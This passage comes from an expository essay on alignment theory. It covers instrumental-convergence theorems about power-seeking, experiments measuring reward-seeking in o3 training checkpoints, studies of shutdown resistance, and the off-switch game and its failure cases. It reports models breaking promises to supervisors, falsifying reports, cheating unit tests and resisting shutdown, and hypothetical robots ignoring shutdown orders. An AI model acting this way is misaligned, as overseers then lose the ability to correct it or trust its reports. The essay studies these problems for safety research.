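bits. The proof gives each agent a private number and makes the objective depend on their sum. To estimate the sum within $\varepsilon$, an agent has to learn about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of another's number, and the $M$ objectives use separate numbers. (The factor $N^2$ comes from adding the costs for every pair, as if no message could serve two pairs. Agents who passed a running total around a circle would need far fewer bits when $N$ is large.)

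For one person and one AI, the communication needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of unrelated objectives, $M$. A thousand objectives at a precision of 1% would take several thousand bits, which is very little. The bound becomes prohibitive only when $M$ is astronomically large, as it would be if people had a separate, unpredictable preference about every possible situation. Nayebi also proves that the agents can always reach agreement with a number of messages that grows linearly with the number of possible states. A later version adds lower bounds that also grow with the number of states, under extra assumptions about how the agents communicate.

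When Nayebi presented these results online, a reader objected that needing a large number of bits is less of a problem if most of alignment happens in pretraining. Human values might be complex and fragile yet almost entirely deducible from the training text, in which case developers would only need to supply the right pointer to them. Nayebi answered that the bound still applies, because a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses, and building that space during pretraining already requires resolving the same ambiguity. The reader agreed but replied that 30 trillion tokens amount to about $10^{15}$ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

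Both are correct about different questions. The bound applies to the total information from all sources, including pretraining. Whether that total is practical to obtain depends on numbers that neither theorem provides. The requirements below come from the examples above. One human comparison can provide at most one bit.

| Information about preferences | Bits |
|---|---|
| Needed if 1 cell in 1,000 is safe and the most attainable is reachable half the time | 8 |
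| Needed if the most attainable is reachable one time in a million | 4 million |
| Needed for a million outcomes at a terabyte each | $8\times10^{18}$ |
| Available from 300,000 human comparisons | at most 300,000 |
| Available in a reward model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters | at most $1.6\times10^{12}$ |
| Available in 30 trillion tokens | about $10^{15}$, mostly about other things |

In the second row, human comparisons alone don't provide enough information, but adding a small part of the pretraining data would. In the third, pretraining doesn't help either, because no reward model small enough to store could hold the required information. If that row is correct, every proxy fails the theorem's test, just as every proxy fails the unhackable standard, so the theorem gives a developer no reason to prefer one proxy to another. The tail condition of Kwa and colleagues is more useful in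 practice because only some proxies pass it, and developers can often tell which by checking whether the reward has an upper bound.

Even when information about human preferences is easy to obtain, it still has to be built into the training objective, and this is the strongest point in Nayebi's favor. Pretraining text contains the preferences of millions of people who disagree, along with those of fictional villains, and it doesn't identify which ones the designers want. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training runs are a small example. When the panel of strong models stopped grading by the rubric, it mostly preferred answers from the model that hadn't been trained on the rubric. Pretrained models therefore already had the relevant knowledge, but the rubric trained the model toward something else.

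The same example also supports the critic, because the correction only required asking the same models for a direct comparison, not describing human preferences about medical answers in more detail. This works where people have written a lot about what makes a good answer. Marklund and colleagues are most concerned with outcomes unlike anything in the training text, and for those a pointer may have much less to refer to.

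## Theorems that optimal or retargetable agents tend to seek power

Marklund and colleagues asked how much a designer must tell a capable agent before its objective is safe. An older group of theorems describes what capable agents do under most objectives, good or bad. These theorems build on the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same things because those things help with almost any goal. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to sell shoes can both use money and computers, and neither can make further progress if someone switches it off. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made this case informally in 2008 and 2012, and sceptics replied that they were projecting human instincts onto machines.

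Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that, in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Two later papers tried to extend the result to agents more like the ones people train.

### Power as average attainable value

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting over time. It has finitely many states and actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. The agent can see which state it is in. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so a higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to distant rewards. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

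Turner and colleagues fix the environment and ask what optimal policies do as the rewards vary. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$, they record how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}],$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state visited at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. As in Skalse and colleagues' proof, multiplying the visit counts by the rewards gives the policy's value. The set of all such lists that an agent can achieve from $s$ is a precise version of "the options open from here", and it doesn't depend on any goal.

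They then define the power of a state as the value that an optimal agent could attain from it, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy for $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

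For example, suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms. Once it enters a room, it stays there. If the reward of every state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

Staying on is optimal for the robot when

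$$(1-\gamma)\,R(\text{hallway}) + \gamma \max(R_A, R_B, R_C) > R(\text{off}).$$

Since $R(\text{off})$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this equals the average of the left side, which is $\tfrac12(1-\gamma) + \tfrac34\gamma = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}$. For a robot that cares only about the next step, the probability that it should stay on is $\tfrac12$, and this rises towards $\tfrac34$ as the robot becomes more far-sighted.

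### What "most reward functions" means

The three-in-four result for a far-sighted robot doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. Take any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, and assign them to the four end states. There are 24 ways to do this, and in six of them the 10 is assigned to "off". The robot should shut down in those six cases and stay on in the other eighteen.

Turner and colleagues use "orbit" for a reward function together with all its rearrangements. When they say that most reward functions favour one action over another, they mean, without assigning any probabilities, that in every orbit at least as many members favour the first action as favour the second.

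The proof takes each reward function under which shutting down is best and swaps the rewards of "off" and room A, which produces a partner under which entering room A is best. No two reward functions share a partner, so those that favour shutdown can't outnumber the rest. The argument works whenever the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow the other. This condition usually holds for shutdown when an agent maximizes its long-run average reward, because being off is a single end state and most environments contain many others. In Pac-Man, for example, death leads to one final screen, while survival leaves thousands of possible endings.

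The result isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the action that leads to less power is optimal for twice as many reward functions.

Their definition also counts options that an agent might never find. In another of their examples, one state leads to three end states, but two of them can be reached only through two particular actions out of $10^{10^{10}}$. An agent that learns by trial and error will not discover either. This is the coverage problem again, and Turner and colleagues respond with a second definition of power that depends on the policies an agent knows.

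"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that its theorem covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. It conjectures that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem's agent knows its own reward function, unlike the machine in the off-switch game, whose uncertainty about the reward gives it a reason to allow shutdown.

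### Replacing optimality with retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the requirement of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter $\theta$ and selects an outcome, possibly at random. The parameter might be a reward function, and the procedure might be a whole training run followed by the trained policy's behaviour. The probability that the outcome falls in a set $B$ is $p(B \mid \theta)$.

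The procedure is $n$-retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, for every parameter that favours $A$, there are $n$ ways to rearrange it so that it favours $B$. The rearranged parameters must be allowed ones, and no two may be the same, even if they come from different starting parameters. Each parameter that favours $A$ therefore has $n$ partners of its own that favour $B$, so every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many parameters favouring $B$ as favouring $A$. The robot can swap the reward of "off" with that of any of the three rooms, so $n$ is 3. Of the parameters that favour either side, at least three quarters therefore favour staying on. The 2019 pairing argument could only show that at least half do.

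Retargetable agents include those that maximize reward, those that choose an outcome at random, and simple learners that try each action and then repeat the best one. A procedure that always shuts down, whatever its parameter is, is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, an older algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the reward could send it elsewhere. Suppose instead that an algorithm can explore three more rooms, and that the reward depends on the items the player holds at the end. The first room contains a key and the others contain a sword. If training produces a policy that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values would produce a policy that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms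 are more retargetable in general, and that sufficiently capable training methods will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

Because the theorem is so general, most of the work in applying it is showing that a given training method is retargetable. The result also depends on what the parameter rearranges. Suppose one of the player's five opening moves is safe and the other four are fatal. If the parameter rearranges rewards over final outcomes, most rearrangements keep the player alive. If it rearranges rewards over the opening moves, at least four times as many rearrangements lead the player to a fatal move as to the safe one. The theorem covers both cases, but only the first looks like power-seeking.

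For language models, this matches the distinction Marklund and colleagues drew between consequentialist and deontological objectives. Agentic training with unit tests rewards outcomes, the case Turner and Tadepalli worry about. Distillation and reward models that score a single chatbot response reward the model's words themselves.

### Goals that fit the training data

Another weakness is that both papers count every possible reward function, while training is supposed to rule out most of them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only those in the "training-compatible goal set", the reward functions under which the trained agent's actions were the best available in every state it visited during training.

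The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Training never reached the states that follow, so rearranging their rewards leaves the goal just as compatible as before. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose shutdown is optimal under some compatible goal. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once.
2. Take another state to which the agent can keep returning. If it is far-sighted enough, its discounted visits to that state add up to more than one.
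3. Since shutdown still wins and no reward is negative, the shutdown reward must be higher than the other state's reward.
4. Swap the two rewards. Returning to the other state now earns the high reward more than once, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

With $n$ such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals. In the robot's building this bound is again 3/4, which is conservative. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a room that gives a reward of 2 at every step has a discounted value of 18, so the robot stays on even if shutting down gives a single reward of 10.

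| Work | What it stops assuming | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | A particular goal | An optimal policy in a finite, fully observed environment |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Optimality and full observability | A procedure that is retargetable over outcomes |
| Krakovna and Kramar | That training has no influence on the goal | A learned goal, drawn uniformly from those that fit the training data and pursued optimally in a finite environment |

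Krakovna and Kramar reintroduced many of the assumptions that Turner and Tadepalli had removed. Their result also requires that rewards are never negative, because an agent that receives a negative reward at every step may do better by stopping. They assume that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new situation. This is reasonable for a game-playing agent on an unfamiliar level, but less so for a language model, because an agent trained to run commands and edit files will mostly do the same in deployment.

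### Is a count of goals evidence about training?

None of these papers has data on how often training produces each goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and they add that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Even a moderate bias can reverse the result. In the robot example, six of the 24 rearrangements favour shutdown. If training makes each of those six ten times as likely as each of the others, the probability that the robot shuts down is 60/78, or 77%.

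Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized counting arguments in a 2024 essay. Their main target was a related argument that trained models would scheme against their developers. Their best point is an analogy with ordinary machine learning. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to label 1,000 new pictures as cats or dogs while still labelling every training picture correctly, and nearly all of them get about half of the new pictures wrong. A counting argument would imply that neural networks fail on new pictures. But the networks usually succeed, because training doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit its data.

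This is a serious problem for Krakovna and Kramar, whose uniform draw is the same kind of assumption. Pretraining makes that assumption harder to defend, because a model that has read much of the internet starts with strong tendencies. "Do what the user asked and then stop" is presumably much more likely to emerge than an arbitrary list of rewards for states. But if we reject the theorem's number for this reason, we have no other number to replace it. Human writing is full of characters who want to stay alive, so the bias from pretraining could make power-seeking either more or less likely. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to specify rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking, even when designers try. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from their theorem.

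### Reward and what trained policies pursue

Turner later raised a different objection to the first paper. Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" argues that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will have reward as its goal. If a response scores well, the algorithm strengthens whatever computations produced it, and those computations may involve no concept of reward. In the game CoinRun, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. Turner has since said that the 2019 paper mistakenly treats reward as the agent's goal, and considers optimal policies a misleading frame for alignment.

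This applies less to the two later papers. Krakovna and Kramar allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward, and give CoinRun as an example. Turner and Tadepalli's result requires only that changing the reward changes what the trained policy brings about. They speculate that it would, because different rewards would train different goals into the network.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would select for power-seeking goals in particular. In its account, a policy with broad, misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalize anything else, so it would earn high reward and training would reinforce those goals. This argument doesn't rely on counting goals, but it does assume that such a policy appears in the first place, and a well-intentioned policy that behaves equally well would earn the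 same reinforcement.

### How strong a conclusion the theorems support

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mostly leaves the mathematics alone and disputes what follows from it. Three claims often go by the name of instrumental convergence:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many kinds of agent are likely to pursue power.
- Many kinds of agent are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

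Arguments for an existential catastrophe need the claim that an agent would sacrifice everything else for a goal such as avoiding shutdown. A theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish this. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his own goals, but that he still wouldn't rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

That is a fair reading of what Turner and colleagues proved, but the bank example is less damaging than it looks. Some reward functions give a low value to every state in which somebody has robbed a bank, and the theorem already counts these functions, though they are a small part of the total. Thorstad needs real agents to be much more likely to have such goals than the count implies, which is again the objection that goals aren't equally likely.

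His other main argument, which is more fundamental, replaces the robot's off state with "Dreamland", a network of ten harmless states in which the robot only counts sheep and which it can never leave. Ten of the 13 places the robot can end up are now in Dreamland, so by the same count a far-sighted robot should enter it under 10/13 (77%) of reward functions. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers could easily make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sensible agent would see no real difference between counting one sheep and counting another. That would make the number of states the wrong thing to count, which would also undermine the original argument about shutdown.

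A defender could count features that an agent might care about and give equal value to states that share the same features, as Turner and Tadepalli do with the key and the sword. This removes the trick with the sheep, but the answer then depends on which features someone chooses. Marklund and colleagues had the same difficulty when they grouped outcomes into cells.

Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand human values too well to make crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This is rather weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question shows that it can identify the acceptable answer, but it may behave differently during a task.

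Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to preserve what is right in the idea that agents tend to seek power. He replaces the Markov decision process and its discounted rewards with finite decision trees, in which the agent maximizes expected utility over final outcomes. The agent's utilities are random and meet three conditions: rearranging them doesn't change their probability, no pattern of utilities is impossible, and the agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes. At each point in the tree, the agent has a set of available lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about.

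In the simplest of his definitions, one position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. He proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Suppose the robot could still switch itself off after reaching the hallway. It would strictly prefer the hallway whenever its favourite outcome was one of the rooms, which has a probability of 3/4. Otherwise it would have no preference, and if it then tossed a coin, its overall probability of choosing the hallway would be 7/8.

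A stricter definition gives a stronger result. Suppose that without the agent, each of three outcomes has a one-in-three chance, and that an agent which stays on can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes then prefers to stay on, because it can do slightly better that way, and it would even accept a small risk of something bad to do so. This result doesn't depend on how many goals favor each option, so Belrose and Pope's objection doesn't apply.

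However, real choices rarely have this form, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney also tries a broader definition that allows relabelling, as in Turner and colleagues' theorem, but the result is then weaker. In his example, one action gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other leads to a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second action offers more options, but the agent should take it exactly when it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which is half the time. Both lotteries shift probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, and one just shifts more, so having both doesn't make the agent more likely to choose that action.

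Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence claim "contains at least an element of truth" but may predict little, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He expects it to predict more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, a case that no current training pipeline tests.

### Measuring whether models pursue reward

Whether trained models pursue reward is partly an empirical question, which Apollo Research and OpenAI studied together. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Their accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that this differs from reward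 hacking, because a model can hack a test out of narrow habit without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well while the grader rewards good behaviour.

That last possibility makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two copies of a model different beliefs by fine-tuning each on invented articles, memos and textbook passages, about 4,600 for each belief. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. None of the documents show a model acting on them. The more the copies' code differs in the direction of what each believes its grader prefers, the more reward-seeking the original model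 was.

The conflict between two authorities is essential. In early trials, the researchers instilled only one authority's preference at a time. Models trained to please OpenAI's leadership then adopted a preference the documents attributed to EU law, because they reasoned that the leadership would want to comply.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

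They then applied it to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. Each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned copies to cover three style preferences, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to authority. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

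Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

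The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on unit tests. For list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed its training more deeply.

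The increase during reinforcement learning comes from a single run of one model family, on mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model would be hard to interpret. They conclude that reinforcement learning *can* increase reward-seeking. Apollo Research states on its website that the paper found production reinforcement learning "increases reward-seeking", which is a stronger claim than one run can support.

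### Do the experiments test the theorems?

The premise that a policy pursues reward described the late o3 checkpoint better than the early one. This doesn't contradict Turner's argument that reward need not become what a policy pursues. But if the same happens in other runs, longer reinforcement learning makes the oldest of the three papers somewhat more relevant to trained models, at least in this respect.

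The experiments also come close to measuring retargetability. Changing a belief redirected the model from one coding style to another, and the effect grew during training, much as Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better training would make agents easier to redirect. However, their parameter is an input to training, while this one is a belief inside a trained model. The model also had only one option on each side, loops or comprehensions. The theorem predicts a tendency only when one side has more options, so it makes no prediction about this choice.

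Reward-seeking doesn't imply power-seeking. A model that wants its grader's approval has one particular goal, so the share of all possible goals that favour avoiding shutdown doesn't determine what this model would do. It would accept shutdown if it believed the grader rewarded that, but resist if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means. The exception is a model that seeks approval in order to avoid modification or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues point out that their definition of reward-seeking doesn't separate such a model from one that values approval for its own sake.

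They didn't measure whether the checkpoints gathered resources or tried to keep running. *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) comes closer to the theorems' conclusion. Its title also suggests that these models resist shutdown because training rewarded them for finishing tasks and shutdown would stop them from finishing, an explanation that doesn't need a counting argument.

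An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give an agent many goals and vary how many outcomes remain open if it stays on, while keeping its unfinished task the same. If goals were spread evenly, the rate of resistance to shutdown should rise from one half with one open outcome to three quarters with three and nine tenths with nine. If the agent resists only because shutdown would interrupt its task, the number of open outcomes should make no difference. Running the test on early and late checkpoints of the same model would show whether reinforcement learning had changed the result.

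## The off-switch game and learning what people want

The agents in the power-seeking theorems have fixed goals, and shutdown would interfere with most of those goals. In 2016 a group at Berkeley studied a different design, a machine that tries to give a particular person what they want but has to learn what that is.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning what people want as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions and a parameter $\theta$ that represents the human's preferences. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible $\theta$, and the human knows this prior too. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. If a robot watched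 people drink coffee in the morning and adopted the inferred reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself, whereas in the cooperative game it would try to get coffee for the person.

When the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A human with $\theta = 0.52$ who was working alone would do best by making two paperclips. A robot that assumed the human had chosen the items only for their own value would guess that $\theta$ is about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less, a robot that recognizes this as a signal that $\theta$ is near 0.5 makes 50 of each, worth 50.

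### What asking is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to one decision. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human and doesn't know $U$. It can go ahead, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait while the human decides. A human who knows $U$ and chooses well allows the action only if $U$ isn't negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0. The same is true of the averages:

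$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks that $U$ could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose $U$ is $+3$ with probability 0.6 and $-2$ with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $1.8 - 0.8 = 1.0$. Waiting is worth 1.8, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. Good actions go ahead with probability $1-e$ and bad ones with probability $e$, so waiting is worth

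$$1.8(1-e) - 0.8e = 1.8 - 2.6e.$$

This falls below 1.0 once $e$ exceeds about 0.31. In general, let $G = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ be the expected benefit and $L = \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$ the expected harm. Acting has expected value $G - L$ and waiting has expected value $(1-e)G - eL$, so waiting is better only if $e < L/(G+L)$.

| Robot's belief about $U$ | Acting | Waiting, if the human never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
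|---|---|---|---|
| $+3$ (60%) or $-2$ (40%) | 1.00 | 1.80 | 31% |
| $+3$ (99%) or $-2$ (1%) | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.7% |
| $+3$ (99%) or $-200$ (1%) | 0.97 | 2.97 | 40% |

A confident robot will therefore defer only to a human who rarely makes mistakes, unless it also believes that the unlikely bad outcome would be very bad. A robot that is certain the action is good has $L = 0$, so it acts alone if there is any chance of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

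A fixed $e$ is a simplification, since the fallible human in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model makes more mistakes when less is at stake. With a moderate amount of noise, the human in the first example would wrongly block the good action 5% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting would still be worth about 1.62. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

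Designers can make a robot more deferential by making it very unsure what people want, but this also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that exaggerating the uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

### The agent that the proof needs

The result depends on four assumptions about the robot and the human:

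- The robot has an explicit belief about what the human wants.
- It chooses whatever has the highest expected value under that belief.
- Its prior is the actual distribution from which the human's preferences come.
- The human's choice depends on $U$. If the switch went off at random, like a lightning strike, waiting could never be worth more than the better of acting and stopping.

No mainstream pipeline for language models builds such an agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the standard fact that an agent that can't learn any more about its reward function behaves as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one. This explains why RLHF leaves no room for deference. RLHF usually puts the model in this position, because people compare finished responses and the model can't wait for their opinion halfway through. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues,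 2025) points out that rewarding single responses also discourages clarifying questions.

Reinforcement learning on unit tests resembles the off-switch game even less, because usually nobody is there to answer the model's questions. A model that stops to ask gets whatever score the tests give unfinished code. The developers may be very unsure what users want, but when they choose the score, they fix the objective the model is trained on.

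*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that nothing in the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility. That is true, but the architecture is probably the smaller obstacle. A network could learn to act as if it had beliefs about a person's goal if it were rewarded in training for achieving that goal without being told what it was. A chatbot may ask before deleting files because people in its training text would ask, or because raters liked it. In either case the behaviour is useful, but the off-switch theorem doesn't explain it.

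### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Even a developer who built the agent as specified could get the prior wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a single sign error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the gamble is worth either 2 or $-50$. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty robot calculates that the gamble is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing it learns about $\theta$ can change its choice. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it values shutting down at 0.

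This robot is uncertain about $\theta$, as the theory requires. But the gamble looks good under both hypotheses the robot considers, so its expected harm $L$ is zero. The combination of a faulty robot and $\theta = 1$ occurs only 5% of the time, but it accounts for an average loss of 2.5, more than the robot can gain in all the other cases combined.

Carey then tries a shutdown command that the robot's program forces it to obey. The human orders the safe action and presses the button if the robot disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. This fails when the robot can avoid the place where the button works, because the faulty robot goes around it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the healthy robots shut down as well. Giving it the reward it would have expected from continuing works if the detour slightly lowers its reward but fails if the detour slightly raises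 it.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module, simple enough to verify, and that the rest of the system should have no reason to remove or avoid it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which takes a related approach, proves that in a class of environments where an agent can tamper with its reward, no agent maximizing a single stream of reward can meet all five of the usual criteria for accepting correction. Its proposed agent has several separate rewards in strict order of priority, and considers the task only after the safety rewards have ruled actions out. Most of the 2026 recipes train on one combined score, which doesn't enforce this order.

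Neth's objections apply even when there is no programming mistake. In the main example, an AI assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from $-10$ to 90. On average, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking a reliable Alice is worth 40.5. Here $G$ is 40.5 and $L$ is 0.5, so Rob should book without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is above $0.5/41$, or about 1.2%. Alice might misspeak, lie or be wrong about what she wants. At any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough will act without asking.

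Rob could listen to Alice first and then decide. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this never lowers expected value for an ideal agent. But at an error rate of 2%, Rob would listen and then book the hotel whatever Alice said. Good's theorem also requires an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to hear the answer.

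One reply is that a robot that overrules a mistaken human is doing the right thing. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an open disagreement about this, with Milli and colleagues considering such disobedience a feature and Carey considering it a bug. Neth accepts that Rob's choice is reasonable if Rob's prior is. But the point of the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't have to write down the right reward function, and writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard. This seems to me the strongest objection to the original claim.

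Another reply is that failures to defer would be rare or minor. Rob estimates that asking a perfectly reliable Alice would add only 0.5 to a value of 40. The third row of the table shows that even a 1% chance of severe harm makes it worthwhile to ask a very unreliable human. Neth worries about a robot that carries out a plan to stop climate change which permanently turns the sky orange. To do that without asking, the robot would have to think it very unlikely that people would mind much. So Neth's objection requires the robot to have a bad prior, as Carey's does, as well as a doubtful signal.

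The inequality can fail even when the prior is correct and the human never errs. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing the code's version, and their best policy is to allow it on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0. The two can do better if the assistant sometimes acts without asking. A coding agent that has read thousands of files its user hasn't opened is in a similar position, so this case may matter more in 2026 than the hotel example.

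### AssistanceZero

For years, the main obstacle to building the agent was computation. The 2016 work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning proved that the game reduces to a single-agent problem with a hidden state, but the number of actions in that problem grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor from the computation and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Experiments still used small grids and fewer than 20 possible goals.

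Laidlaw and colleagues moved to Minecraft, where there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human has a plan for a house, and an assistant that can't see the plan helps build it in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Both players earn $+1$ for each correct change and $-1$ for each wrong one, whoever makes it.

PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, did badly. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best PPO variant contributed 7% of the house. One variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the human from building.

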